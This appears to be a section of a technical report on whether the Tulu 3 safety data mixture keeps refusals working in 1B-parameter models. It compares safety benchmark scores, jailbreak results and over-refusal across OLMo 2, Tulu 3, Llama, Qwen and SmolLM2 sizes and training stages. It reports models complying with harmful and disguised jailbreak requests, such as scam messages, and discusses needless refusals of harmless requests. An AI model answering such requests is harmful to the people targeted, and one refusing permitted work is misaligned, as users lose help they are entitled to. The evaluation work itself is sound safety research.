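The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Ai2 found that the 70B model needed a lower learning rate than the 8B model. For the 405B model, Ai2 kept the 70B values because a full search would have taken too much compute.

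Safety was one of the 12 scores that Ai2 averaged when it compared mixes, so a gain in mathematics could outweigh a small loss in safety. For the RLVR stage at 8B, Ai2 picked the final version of the model by its results on MATH and IFEval.

The SFT stage gives the cleanest comparison of the two sizes because both models trained on the same data. The 8B model's safety average was 93.1 and the 70B model's was 94.4. With the older Tulu 2 mix, the scores were 70.7 and 68.8. Changing the mix shifted the average by more than 20 points at both sizes, while changing the size shifted it by less than 2 points with either mix.

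This looks inconsistent with Meta's finding that its 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70B model. It may be that 12% is more than enough for either size, so both are close to the best score this kind of training can reach, and a difference might appear with a smaller share. Ai2's average would also hide most of any difference in over-refusal, which Meta measured separately. The SFT models scored 90.4 and 91.1 on XSTest, the Tulu 3 test with the most harmless prompts, so that test shows no sign of a large gap.

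Differences of a point or two from a single training run are weak evidence, because scores vary with the random seed. Across the three seeds at 70B, the average over all skills ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, and Ai2 kept the best run. Lambert and colleagues don't report the safety score for each seed.

### Safety scores at 8B, 70B and 405B

After all three training stages, Lambert and colleagues report a safety average of 85.5 for the 8B model, 88.3 for the 70B and 86.7 for the 405B. All three are lower than after SFT, and the drop is largest at 8B. The final scores don't rise steadily with size, and Walsh and colleagues give a lower figure of 75.4 for the 8B model, which would make the gap to 70B much wider. The DPO data and training settings also differ between sizes, so the three scores can't be reliably extrapolated to 1B.

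The individual tests are more useful than the average for judging where size might matter.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 8B | Tulu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 82.8 | 94.7 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 92.7 | 93.3 | 92.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 86.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 78.8 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 45.0 | 62.0 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 65.6 | 78.8 | 86.2 |
| Average | 75.2 | 85.5 | 88.3 |

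Two tests of disguised requests, Do-Anything-Now and WildJailbreakTest, account for more than three quarters of the 70B model's lead over the 8B. The pattern was similar after SFT, when both had trained on identical data. The 70B model then led by 5.4 points on Do-Anything-Now and 1.9 on WildJailbreakTest, and was within 0.7 points of the 8B on every other test. A larger model seems to have more room to improve on disguised requests than on direct ones, which both sizes handle well.

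Tulu 3 8B also does much better than Llama 3.1 8B on every test except XSTest, where they are about level. Some of that lead may come from training on prompts that resemble the tests. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful prompts, notes a similar overlap between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which both draw on WildChat. To see how much this mattered for detection, the researchers tested their detector on 412 WildJailbreak prompts that share little wording with WildGuardMix and use tactics missing from it. The detector did only modestly worse on these. That is reassuring, but a chat model has to respond well in addition to recognizing harm, and nobody seems to have run the same check on Tulu 3.

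Direct overlap between training and test prompts is a more practical problem. Lambert and colleagues counted a test prompt as overlapping if more than half of its tokens fell within eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. By this measure, the original WildGuardMix overlapped with 39.7% of Do-Anything-Now and 19.0% of JailbreakTrigger, and WildJailbreak overlapped with 8.2% of WildGuardTest and 6.3% of HarmBench. Ai2 removed the matching examples, about 1% of each dataset, and published the cleaned versions. If the developer trains a 1B model on the original datasets instead, its safety scores could be inflated. The cleaning misses paraphrases, because Ai2 found them hard to distinguish from prompts that are merely similar.

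### Which harmful requests the 8B model answers

The averages can also hide weak spots in particular subjects. Lambert and colleagues give refusal rates on HarmBench by type of risk.

| Risk | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Tulu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Copyright violations | 75.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| Cybercrime and unauthorized intrusion | 76.9 | 88.5 | 96.2 |
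| Harassment and bullying | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| General harm | 88.9 | 94.4 | 83.3 |
| Illegal activities | 96.2 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 66.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |

Most of Tulu 3 8B's remaining failures involve misinformation. Based on the percentages, it answered about 17 of the 321 harmful requests, and 11 of those 17 asked for false or misleading content. The general harm category seems to have only 18 prompts, so the model's poor score there reflects just three answers.

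The same model refused 95.3% of the requests for misleading information on WildGuardTest, and between 95.0% and 100% in every other category. The two tests may define misinformation differently, or the model may do better on WildGuardTest because its training prompts came from the same project. If the training prompts are the reason, the 79.6% is a better guide to what users would see.

On WildGuardTest, Llama 3.1 8B refused 51.2% of requests for misleading information. It refused 64.6% of requests for help with cyberattacks, while Tulu 3 8B refused 95.8%. So the biggest gains are in subjects where a harmful request can look like ordinary writing or programming. These subjects may also be the hardest for a 1B model to learn, since a harmless request for a persuasive article about vaccines differs from a harmful one mainly in whether its claims are true.

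### What could fail at 1B

None of these experiments used a 1B model, so what follows are hypotheses about where the mixture might stop working.

The 12% share of safety data that worked at 8B and 70B could be too small at 1B if the trend in Meta's experiment continues below 8B. A developer could also make the share too large by accident. If they kept all 110,983 safety prompts but cut the other 828,361 examples to 100,000 to save time, safety data would make up 53% of the mix, and the model might over-refuse, as the Portuguese 1B model did when its share of general data fell.

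The share of examples may not be the right thing to hold constant, either. In SFT, Ai2 sums the loss over all tokens, so a 500-token answer has ten times the weight of a 50-token refusal. If refusals made up 6% of the examples and were a fifth as long as the other answers, they would make up about 1.3% of the tokens the model trains on. Some training software instead averages the loss within each example or small group of examples, which gives short refusals more weight. Two developers could therefore train on the same data and get quite different refusal rates.

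The learning rate may also not carry over to a 1B model. Ai2 used 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 70B and 5 × 10⁻⁶ at 8B, so the best value at 1B may be higher still. A 1B model trained at the 8B rate might learn the typical wording of a refusal without learning reliably when to use it. Too high a rate could make it refuse too broadly, or cause later training to undo the refusals it had learned. Finding the best rate requires trying several and recording refusal and over-refusal separately, because the best rate for mathematics may not be the best for safety.

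The hardest problem may be telling a disguised harmful request from a harmless one that resembles it. To treat the two requests about the grandmother differently, a model has to work out how someone could use the text outside the novel. Apparently, an 8B model can often do this. A 1B model might instead learn a shortcut, such as refusing any request that mentions both a novel and a bank password.

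Over-refusal counts so little in the safety average that a model with this shortcut could match Tulu 3 8B's score while refusing a harmless request to write the scene where the grandmother hangs up. Separate refusal rates for the harmful and harmless prompts in WildJailbreakTest would reveal this, but Lambert and colleagues publish only the combined score, even for the 8B model.

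## The same recipe at 1B: OLMo 2 Instruct across sizes and training stages

OLMo 2 comes closest to a published test of these hypotheses. Ai2 trained base models of four sizes with SFT, DPO and then RLVR, and Walsh and colleagues report the Tulu 3 safety average after each stage.

| Size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR (final) | Change from SFT to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 | −5.6 |
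| 7B | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 | −1.3 |
| 13B | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 | −4.6 |
| 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 | −7.9 |

The final 1B model scores 5.7 points below the 7B and 2.1 below the 13B, but 1.7 above the 32B. The 7B scores highest and the 32B lowest, whereas scores would rise with size if smaller models simply got less out of the safety data.

The 32B model again scored lower than the 7B when Ai2 retested both OLMo 2 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Ai2's next family of models, reports 91.1 for the 7B and 84.2 for the 32B. The gap of 6.9 points is close to the original 7.4, though the scores themselves aren't comparable with the earlier ones because Ai2 had revised its test suite. The new tests did not include the 1B model.

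Small gaps in the table could be chance. Based on the number of prompts in the six tests, the standard error of the average is roughly 0.6 points, so two equally safe models could easily differ by a point or more. Retraining a model with a different random seed would add more variation. The 1B model scores too far below the 7B to dismiss the gap as chance, but its lead over the 32B is borderline.

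### What else differed between the sizes

Walsh and colleagues describe the post-training of the 7B and 13B models in detail and say the 1B and 32B followed "very similar recipes". The recipes still differed in several ways that could affect safety.

| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 4.05 trillion | 4.05 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 6.6 trillion |
| Runs averaged to make the base model | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
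| SFT prompts | 866,138 | 939,104 | 939,104 | 866,138 |
| SFT learning rate | Not listed | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DPO prompts | Not listed | 366,700 | 377,700 | Not listed |
| DPO learning rate | Not listed | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| RLVR algorithm | GRPO | PPO | PPO, three rounds | GRPO |
| RLVR learning rate | Not listed | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The change in SFT data is probably the least important of these. Ai2 removed about 73,000 prompts for the 1B and 32B models. If all the safety prompts stayed in, their share of the mix rose by only about one percentage point. One filter was meant to stop models from opening answers with "As an AI language model", which is also how many refusals begin, so it could have had a small effect on refusals.

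The learning rates vary much more. The 7B model's SFT rate was five times the 32B's, but its DPO rate was half the 32B's. A higher DPO rate moves the model further from the SFT model, which had learned to refuse. When Ai2 compared DPO learning rates on development models, it ranked them by an average that left out safety, so preserving refusals didn't improve a rate's ranking. But learning rate can't fully explain the drops in score during DPO. The 13B model had the lowest DPO rate of the three that Ai2 lists, yet its score fell by 4.0 points in that stage, compared with 0.9 at 7B and 1.9 at 32B.

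The DPO pairs differ because Ai2 mixed answers from outside models with answers from an early version of the model being trained. If the 1B model answers a harmful prompt with a clumsy refusal and GPT-4o rates a larger model's answer higher, the refusal may become the rejected answer, and DPO makes the 1B model less likely to write it. This could easily happen more often at smaller sizes, because a small model's answers should be rated lower more often. Walsh and colleagues don't report how many preferred or rejected answers are refusals at any size.

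The final scores are hard to attribute to size mainly because the 1B and the 7B were trained with different DPO pairs and different RLVR algorithms. Both differences affect the model after it has learned most of its refusals. Comparing the 1B with the 32B removes the difference in algorithm but not in DPO pairs.

Neither problem affects the scores after SFT. The 1B and 32B had trained on the same SFT examples and differed mainly in size, pretraining and learning rate. If the 32B's additional pretraining affects safety at all, it should help, so it would tend to exaggerate any weakness in the 1B.

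### After SFT, the sizes are almost level

The 1B model scores 93.2 after SFT and the 32B scores 93.8, a difference that could be due to chance. All four sizes are within 1.4 points of each other. Tulu 3 8B and 70B, which start from a different base model, score 93.1 and 94.4 at the same stage, so all six models, from 1B to 70B, score between 93.1 and 94.6.

Tulu 3 405B is an exception, scoring 87.7 after SFT. It is the largest model trained with the recipe, so its low score isn't evidence of a problem with small models. Ai2 reused the 70B learning rate at 405B without a full search, which may have lowered the score.

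This is the best published evidence that a safety mixture tuned at 8B also works at 1B. If a 1B model needed a much larger share of safety data, as extrapolating from Meta's experiment would suggest, a share of about 12% should have produced a noticeably lower score. A high score isn't automatic at this size, since Ai2 lists 52.0 for its previous 1B OLMo model, though it doesn't say how it post-trained that model.

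The 1B model is much weaker than the 32B at everything else in the suite, which makes the equal safety scores more surprising.

| Test, after SFT | 1B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 safety average | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.4 | 76.1 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 32.8 | 69.7 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 33.8 | 77.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52.1 | 78.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 50.5 | 72.4 |

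One explanation is that most harmful requests are easy enough for a 1B model to recognize. The request for a text that tricks a grandmother out of her bank password contains plenty of clues, which a model can notice even if it does poorly on knowledge tests. The other explanation is that the 1B model refuses too readily, which takes no skill and barely lowers its safety average.

An average of 93.2 could come from a model that refuses about 92% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones. It could also come from a model that refuses every harmful prompt and nearly 40% of the harmless ones, or just over 60% if WildJailbreakTest pools its two sets of prompts. The first model would be excellent for a phone app, while the second would often refuse harmless requests, such as helping someone warn their grandmother about a scam.

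The 32B model's average of 93.8 could come from the same range of scores. Of two models with equal averages, the larger could therefore distinguish the scam request from the warning request while the smaller refuses both. The XSTest scores would make the models' behavior much clearer, but Walsh and colleagues publish only the average for OLMo 2.

### Why the score falls after SFT

The 1B model's safety score drops 3.3 points in DPO and another 2.3 in RLVR. Over the same two stages, the mean of its nine other scores rises from 30.7 to 37.7. GSM8K goes from 52.1 to 68.3 and IFEval from 50.5 to 70.1. Safety is one of the ten scores in Ai2's overall average, so the average still rises from 36.9 to 42.7.

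At 32B, the overall average is 68.8 both before and after RLVR. Safety fell by 6.0 points, which cancelled out an average gain of 0.7 points across the nine other scores.

The safety score fell in both stages at all four OLMo 2 sizes, so the decline is not specific to small models. The decline was smallest at 7B and largest at 32B. The last stage doesn't always lower the score, though. Tulu 3 405B's score fell from 87.7 after SFT to 85.5 after DPO, then rose to 86.7 after RLVR.

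#### Could the fall be a correction of over-refusal?

A model that refuses too many harmless prompts after SFT should refuse fewer of them by the end of training. That correction raises the safety average, so it can't by itself explain a drop in the score.

With Δr for the change in the refusal rate on harmful prompts and Δo for the change in the over-refusal rate, the change in the average is approximately

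0.82Δr − 0.18Δo,

or 0.89Δr − 0.11Δo if WildJailbreakTest pools its prompts. As before, this assumes that each rate is the same on every test. For the 1B model the average changed by −5.6 points, so any change in over-refusal implies a particular change in refusals of harmful prompts.

| Change in over-refusal rate | Change in refusal rate | Change in refusal rate if pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Up 10 points | Down 4.6 | Down 5.1 |
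| None | Down 6.8 | Down 6.3 |
| Down 10 points | Down 9.0 | Down 7.5 |
| Down 20 points | Down 11.2 | Down 8.8 |

The 1B model almost certainly answers more harmful requests at the end of training than it did after SFT. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts could have stayed constant only if over-refusal rose by more than 30 percentage points, which seems very unlikely in later stages that made the model more helpful. The more those stages reduced over-refusal, the more refusals of harmful prompts the model must have lost.

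It may also answer more of the harmless prompts. The separate XSTest scores that Lambert and colleagues report for Tulu 3 8B offer some evidence for this. Between SFT and the final model, the safety average fell from 93.1 to 85.5 while XSTest rose from 90.4 to 93.3, which is about 13 fewer mistakes on 450 prompts. The final model refused fewer harmful prompts on the suite as a whole, so the XSTest improvement probably came from fewer needless refusals. If all 13 were on harmless prompts, the over-refusal rate on XSTest fell by about five percentage points.

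At 8B, later training seems to have reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Whether the same happened at 1B is unknown. This trade-off could be worthwhile for a general assistant that refused a third of harmless requests after SFT, but if the SFT model rarely refused them, later training would make it comply with more harmful requests for little benefit.

If the 1B model never over-refuses, its final score of 87.6 means that it complies with about 14 or 15% of harmful prompts, up from about 8% after SFT. Much of this compliance is probably on disguised requests, the weakest area for Tulu 3 8B. These figures are consistent with Ai2's caution that the models have had limited safety training and can produce problematic outputs, especially if a user tries to get them.

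#### What DPO might be doing

Ai2 reused many SFT prompts in DPO for OLMo 2, so the DPO data still includes safety prompts. But GPT-4o picked the preferred answers without rating harmlessness, so the preferred answer isn't always a refusal.

The models that wrote the answers vary widely in how readily they refuse. Walsh and colleagues' pool includes GPT-4o itself, recent models such as Qwen2.5 32B, and older or smaller ones such as Falcon 7B, MPT 7B and SmolLM2 1.7B. The same harmful prompt, such as a request for a scam message, probably drew a refusal from some and a usable answer from others. If GPT-4o preferred the harmful answer in even a modest share of cases, DPO would undo some of the refusal behavior SFT had taught.

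This hypothesis is easy to check because the preference data are public. Before training a model, a developer could extract the harmful prompts and count how often the preferred answer is a refusal.

#### What RLVR might be doing

In the RLVR stage, the 1B and 32B models, trained with GRPO, lost 2.3 and 6.0 points, while the 7B and 13B models, trained with PPO, lost 0.4 and 0.6.

Both algorithms reward correct answers. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward, then reinforces answers that earn more than predicted. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. Ai2 used 16 answers per prompt at 32B. If four of the 16 are correct, the average reward is a quarter of the maximum, so GRPO makes the four correct answers more likely and the other 12 less likely.

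Nothing in this description suggests that GRPO should affect refusals more than PPO, and two models per method is very little evidence. The amount of training may matter more. According to Nathan Lambert, the gains from reinforcement learning at 1B were robust and the team "mostly just had to let it keep running". Ai2 also lists an earlier RLVR version as the final 1B model's starting point, which suggests at least two rounds of RLVR. But the 13B model lost only 0.6 points after three rounds of PPO, so several rounds don't necessarily lower the score much.

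Both algorithms also penalize the model for moving away from the version that entered the stage. The penalty is computed on the answers the model writes during training, which here are answers to mathematics problems and prompts with formatting constraints. Scam requests never come up, so the penalty does little to protect the model's response to them. Ai2 set the penalty's coefficient to 0.1 at 32B, as high as any value it used at 13B, and the 32B model's safety score still fell ten times as far as the 13B model's.

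The RLVR reward could explain the direction of the change. On every RLVR prompt, attempting an answer can earn a reward and refusing almost never can, so the model may become more willing to attempt any request, including harmful ones. But it probably refused very few mathematics problems to begin with, so RLVR may have had little refusal to discourage.

Ai2 has released the 1B model's weights from every 20 steps of RLVR. Testing a dozen of these checkpoints would show whether refusals declined steadily or dropped at one point, and whether the mathematics scores had levelled off by then. If they had, the developer could use an earlier checkpoint and keep more of the refusals with little loss in mathematics.

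### Newer evidence from Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues present Olmo 3 only at 7B and 32B, so their paper doesn't extend the comparison down to 1B. It does show how refusals change when Ai2 changes the later training stages. Olmo 3 has an Instruct branch, which answers directly, and a Think branch, which writes out its reasoning first.

Ai2 used the same three safety datasets for Olmo 3 Instruct. They supply 110,295 of the 2,152,112 SFT prompts, almost the same number as in Tulu 3, but 5.1% of the mix instead of 11.8%. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scores 89.5 after SFT, and the final OLMo 2 7B scores 91.1 on the same tests. The smaller share therefore probably did little harm, although much else changed between the two families.

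A large share of safety data can also weaken other skills. In a separate experiment on OLMo 2, Ettinger and colleagues started with a mix of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time. Adding safety data lowered the coding score from 23.2 to 14.0 and IFEval from 61.7 to 56.0. Safety data had almost no effect on other skills at 12% of the Tulu 3 mix, but it evidently can when it makes up as much as half of the training data.

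Olmo 3's DPO data contain 26,671 safety prompts, about 10% of the total. At 7B, the Instruct model's safety average rose from 89.5 after SFT to 89.9 after DPO, then fell to 87.6 after reinforcement learning. At 32B, it fell from 92.1 to 88.9, then rose to 89.5. Both models ended below their SFT scores, as in OLMo 2, but the drops were smaller than those of the OLMo 2 1B and 32B models.

#### An outside test of each stage

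*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the 7B models after every training stage. It used 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, an industry safety test, and 436 from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request. Each model gave one answer per prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer gave real help with the harmful request.

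The table puts their results beside Ai2's safety average. A higher average is better, while a higher share of unsafe answers is worse.

| Branch and measure | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, safety average | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct, unsafe on AILuminate | 4.8% | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| Instruct, unsafe on SORRY-Bench | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Think, safety average | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
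| Think, unsafe on AILuminate | 13.8% | 18.2% | 15.3% |
| Think, unsafe on SORRY-Bench | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.6% |

DPO raised the share of unsafe answers in both branches and on both tests. The Instruct model's unsafe answers rose from roughly 13 to 23 on SORRY-Bench, which could be partly chance, and from about 58 to 107 on AILuminate, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Compliance as measured by SORRY-Bench's own judge, a 7B model, also rose after DPO, from 14.2% to 24.9% for Instruct and from 34.9% to 46.3% for Think.

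These results make it less likely that the fall in OLMo 2 came from something specific to its data or from using WildGuard as the judge. They also count against the simplest explanation, that refusals fade because DPO contains no safety prompts. A tenth of Olmo 3's DPO prompts came from the safety sets, yet unsafe answers still became more common.

How Ai2 built the new pairs may be part of the reason. For many prompts, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. On a harmful prompt, such a pair trains the model to refuse only if the larger model refused and the smaller one did not. If both refused, it mostly trains a better style of refusal. If the larger model complied, it trains compliance. Ettinger and colleagues also found that preferred answers tended to be much longer than rejected ones, which works against refusals because they are usually short.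 They limited the length difference to 100 tokens, but only for ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations.

#### How both measures can rise after DPO

At 7B, Ai2's safety average rose slightly with DPO, while Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers. These results can both be right. A fall in over-refusal would raise Ai2's average, but Latif and colleagues couldn't detect one because all their prompts are harmful. DPO may also have helped with disguised requests, which make up much of the Tulu 3 suite, while Latif and colleagues' main tests consist largely of direct requests.

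The judges' criteria could also explain the difference. If DPO turns a useless answer to a scam request into a convincing scam message, a judge that checks for harmful help would record a new unsafe answer, but one that checks for refusals would record no change. The Instruct model's writing did improve a lot in this stage, with its AlpacaEval 2 score rising from 21.8 to 43.3.

The base model gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Latif and colleagues judged 39.0% of its answers on SORRY-Bench and 35.4% on AILuminate to be unsafe, so more than 60% on each benchmark counted as safe before any post-training. A base model has had little training in refusal, so many of those answers were probably just useless. A 1B model is likely to write more useless answers than a 7B model, so DPO could turn more of them into harmful ones.

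#### When more reinforcement learning raises the score

In the Think branch, Ai2's safety average rose at every stage, from 65.8 to 70.7 at 7B and from 64.8 to 68.8 at 32B. Ai2 later extended reinforcement learning on the 32B model from 750 steps to 2,300, and the model's safety average rose to 83.6.

Unlike OLMo 2, Olmo 3 also trained on general chat in this stage, with a language model scoring the answers. The score may have risen because that model can reward a well-written refusal, which a program checking mathematics cannot do. Ettinger and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning without the chat data, but they compared those runs on instruction following, chat quality and training reward, not on safety. The Think models also had more room to improve because they started about 25 points or more below the Instruct models.

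That low starting point may matter most to someone adapting the safety mixture. For the Think branch, Ai2 reused the Tulu 3 safety prompts but replaced the answers with ones from DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model. The Think models scored about 65 after SFT, close to the 63.6 of a 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Ai2 then started Instruct from the Think SFT model, and another round of SFT on the same safety datasets, without R1's reasoning, raised the 7B score to 89.5.

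Some of that difference comes from writing out the reasoning, and the rest of the training data changed too. Even so, the prompts in a safety mixture don't determine the result alone. A developer who keeps the Tulu 3 prompts but has another model rewrite the answers, perhaps to shorten them for a phone, can't rely on the 93.2 that OLMo 2 1B scored after SFT.

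## Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 at 1B to 3B

OLMo 2 1B has a safety average of 87.6 at the end of training. Ai2 reports 87.2 for Llama 3.2 1B on the same suite and much lower scores for three other small variants. Ai2's table labels the Llama model "Llama 3.1 1B", but Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model is the 8B, so the score almost certainly belongs to Llama 3.2 1B.

### Four small variants on one suite

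A model's safety average limits what its refusal rate can be but doesn't determine it. The last two columns of the table give the share of harmful prompts that each model must refuse to reach its score, first if it answers every harmless prompt and then if it refuses half of them. As before, this assumes that a model's rates are the same on every test. The ranges cover the two ways WildJailbreakTest might combine its harmful and harmless prompts.

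| Model | Safety average | Mean of nine other scores | Refusal rate with no over-refusal | Refusal rate with 50% over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87.2 | 33.9 | 84–86% | 92–95% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77.6 | 37.7 | 73–75% | 81–83% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 70.2 | 34.8 | 64–67% | 73–75% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 52.4 | 32.2 | 42–47% | 53% |

SmolLM2 answers roughly half of the harmful prompts in either case. Over-refusal alone can't explain its low score, because harmless prompts contribute at most 18 points to the average and SmolLM2 is 34.8 points behind Llama. Qwen probably answers more harmful prompts than Llama too, because over-refusal alone could explain the gap between them only if Qwen's over-refusal rate were at least 55 percentage points higher than Llama's.

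General ability doesn't explain the differences either. Llama and SmolLM2 are only 1.7 points apart on the mean of the nine other scores, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. SmolLM2 is also the largest of the four models. Ben Allal and colleagues report that it was pretrained on 11 trillion tokens, compared with 9 trillion for Llama and 18 trillion for Qwen. Post-training is therefore the most likely cause.

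Ai2's table doesn't include Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B. Estimating either model's score from the models just above and below it in size is risky, as the scores of the larger models show.

### Llama and Qwen beside their larger relatives

The table adds the scores that Walsh and colleagues report for larger models from the same two developers.

| Family | 1B or 1.5B | 7B or 8B | 14B | 32B | 70B or 72B |
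|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) and 3.1 | 87.2 | 70.2 | No model | No model | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 77.6 | 75.0 | 79.3 | 82.4 | 87.0 |

In both families, the smallest model scores higher than the 7B or 8B.

#### Llama

Llama 3.2 1B scores 17.0 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, or 12.0 points if the higher 8B score from Lambert and colleagues is right. The gap is surprising because Meta made the 1B by pruning the 8B.

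Part of the lead must come from disguised requests, because the 1B averages at least 11 points more than the 8B on the three jailbreak tests, Do-Anything-Now, JailbreakTrigger and WildJailbreakTest. Even with perfect scores on HarmBench, XSTest and WildGuardTest, the 1B would have to average 74.4 on the jailbreak tests to reach its average of 87.2 over all six. The 8B averages 63.1 on the jailbreak tests in Lambert and colleagues' results. The gap is probably larger than 11 points, since the 1B is unlikely to have perfect scores on the other three tests.

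This could have several explanations. A jailbreak that asks the model to play a character with no morals works only if the model stays in character, and a 1B model may fail to do so and respond to the underlying scam request instead. The 1B model may also refuse more requests overall, including harmless role-play that resembles a jailbreak. Or Meta may have improved its adversarial training data in the two months between the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 releases.

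It is unclear from Meta's model card whether the 1B and 8B models had the same share of safety data. Meta's 8B model needed a larger share than its 70B, so Meta could reasonably have increased the share again at 1B, which could explain the high score.

Even if Meta kept the mixture the same, the result would be hard to apply to other models, because Llama 3.2 1B benefited from pruning and distillation. The same safety data might work less well on a 1B model pretrained from scratch.

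#### Qwen

From 7B to 72B, Qwen2.5's scores rise by about 3.6 points each time the size doubles. If that trend held at smaller sizes, the 1.5B model would score about 67, but it scores 77.6.

Qwen2.5 1.5B scores 2.6 points higher than the 7B model, but this gap could come from a change in the test setup, since Ai2's two published scores for Llama 3.1 8B differ by 5.0 points. It is safer to conclude that the 1.5B does about as well as the 7B on this suite.

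That could mean that Alibaba's safety data work equally well at both sizes, or that Alibaba trained the smaller model on more refusals. Outsiders can't tell which because the data are private. The distinction matters to a developer deciding whether to reuse an 8B safety mixture, but not to someone who only wants to choose a model.

### SmolLM2 has no dedicated refusal data

Although SmolLM2 has the lowest score, it is more useful to that developer because Hugging Face published its training data. Ben Allal and colleagues list 13 sources for SmolTalk, the SFT mix. The table groups some of them by purpose.

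| Source | Examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MagPie-Ultra | 431,000 | General conversation |
| NuminaMath-CoT, MetaMathQA | 162,000 | Mathematics |
| Smol-Summarization | 101,000 | Summarizing |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 100,000 | General instructions and knowledge |
| Smol-Rewrite, Explore-Instruct | 88,200 | Rewriting |
| APIGen | 87,500 | Calling functions in other software |
| Self-OSS-Starcoder2-Instruct | 50,700 | Python code |
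| Smol-Constraints | 36,200 | Detailed constraints on an answer |
| SystemChats 2.0 | 35,900 | Following a system prompt |
| LongAlign | 3,730 | Long documents |
| Everyday-Conversations | 2,380 | Casual chat |

None of these sources is meant to teach refusals. Ben Allal and colleagues built one of them, Smol-Constraints, to resemble IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. They had a 72B Qwen model write requests with detailed constraints, then removed the requests whose constraints conflicted. A model might learn from this set to follow constraints such as answering in exactly three paragraphs, but it wouldn't learn to refuse harmful requests such as help with a scam. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), which compares SmolTalk with the Tulu 3 SFT data, lists Smol-Constraints under "Safety & Non-Compliance", which makes 3.3% of SmolTalk look like safety data.

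SmolTalk may still contain some accidental refusals. Llama 3.1 405B wrote both sides of the conversations in MagPie-Ultra and may sometimes have refused its own requests. Hugging Face then used Llama Guard 3 8B to filter out unsafe requests, so most of the remaining refusals would be responses to requests that the filter classified as safe. Training on them could teach the model to over-refuse without teaching it to recognize a scam.

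The safety labels that Djuhera and colleagues added to SmolTalk and the Tulu 3 data don't show how many refusals either dataset contains, since a dataset could be 99% safe with thousands of refusals or with none. Llama Guard 2 labelled 99.1% of SmolTalk and 97.4% of the Tulu 3 data as safe. About 12% of the Tulu 3 data consists of safety prompts, many of them harmful, so most of the harmful requests must have been labelled safe. This is probably because Llama Guard judged each conversation as a whole, and a conversation in which the assistant refuses to write a scam message is safe.

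Refusals would be easy to count directly. Searching for typical refusal phrases would give a rough count, and WildGuard, the judge used in the Tulu 3 tests, could label the answers more accurately.

Hugging Face also chose the DPO data without regard to refusals. Ben Allal and colleagues tried several public preference sets and picked UltraFeedback because it gave the most consistent improvement across their benchmarks, including those for knowledge and mathematics. They tested the final model on 11 benchmarks, none of which measures safety.

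Even so, by the estimate above, SmolLM2 refuses at least 42% of harmful prompts. Some of these refusals may come from stray refusals in SmolTalk or UltraFeedback, and some from web pages that quote other chatbots. WildGuard may also have mislabelled some confused answers as refusals.

SmolLM2 gives a rough idea of how a small model behaves without deliberate refusal training. After DPO, its safety average is 37.5 points below the 89.9 of OLMo 2 1B, whose training data included a safety mixture. At 8B, removing the mixture lowered the average by only 18.4 points after SFT. The mixture may therefore matter more for small models, but OLMo 2 and SmolLM2 also differ in their base models and the rest of their data. Training the SmolLM2 base model on the Tulu 3 data would be a fairer test. Two research teams have done this, though neither was studying refusal.

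### SmolTulu and the learning rate

*SmolTulu* (Alrashed, 2024) applied the Tulu 3 recipe to the SmolLM2 1.7B base model. The SFT stage used the full Tulu 3 mix, including its safety prompts. The DPO stage used the preference pairs Ai2 made for Tulu 3 8B. Alrashed also tried RLVR but didn't have the compute to search for good settings, so the released model was trained only with SFT and DPO.

SmolTulu and the official SmolLM2 instruct model form a natural experiment because they share a base model, but only SmolTulu was trained with the safety mixture. However, Alrashed compared the two only on seven tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and reported no refusal, over-refusal or jailbreak results for the chat model.

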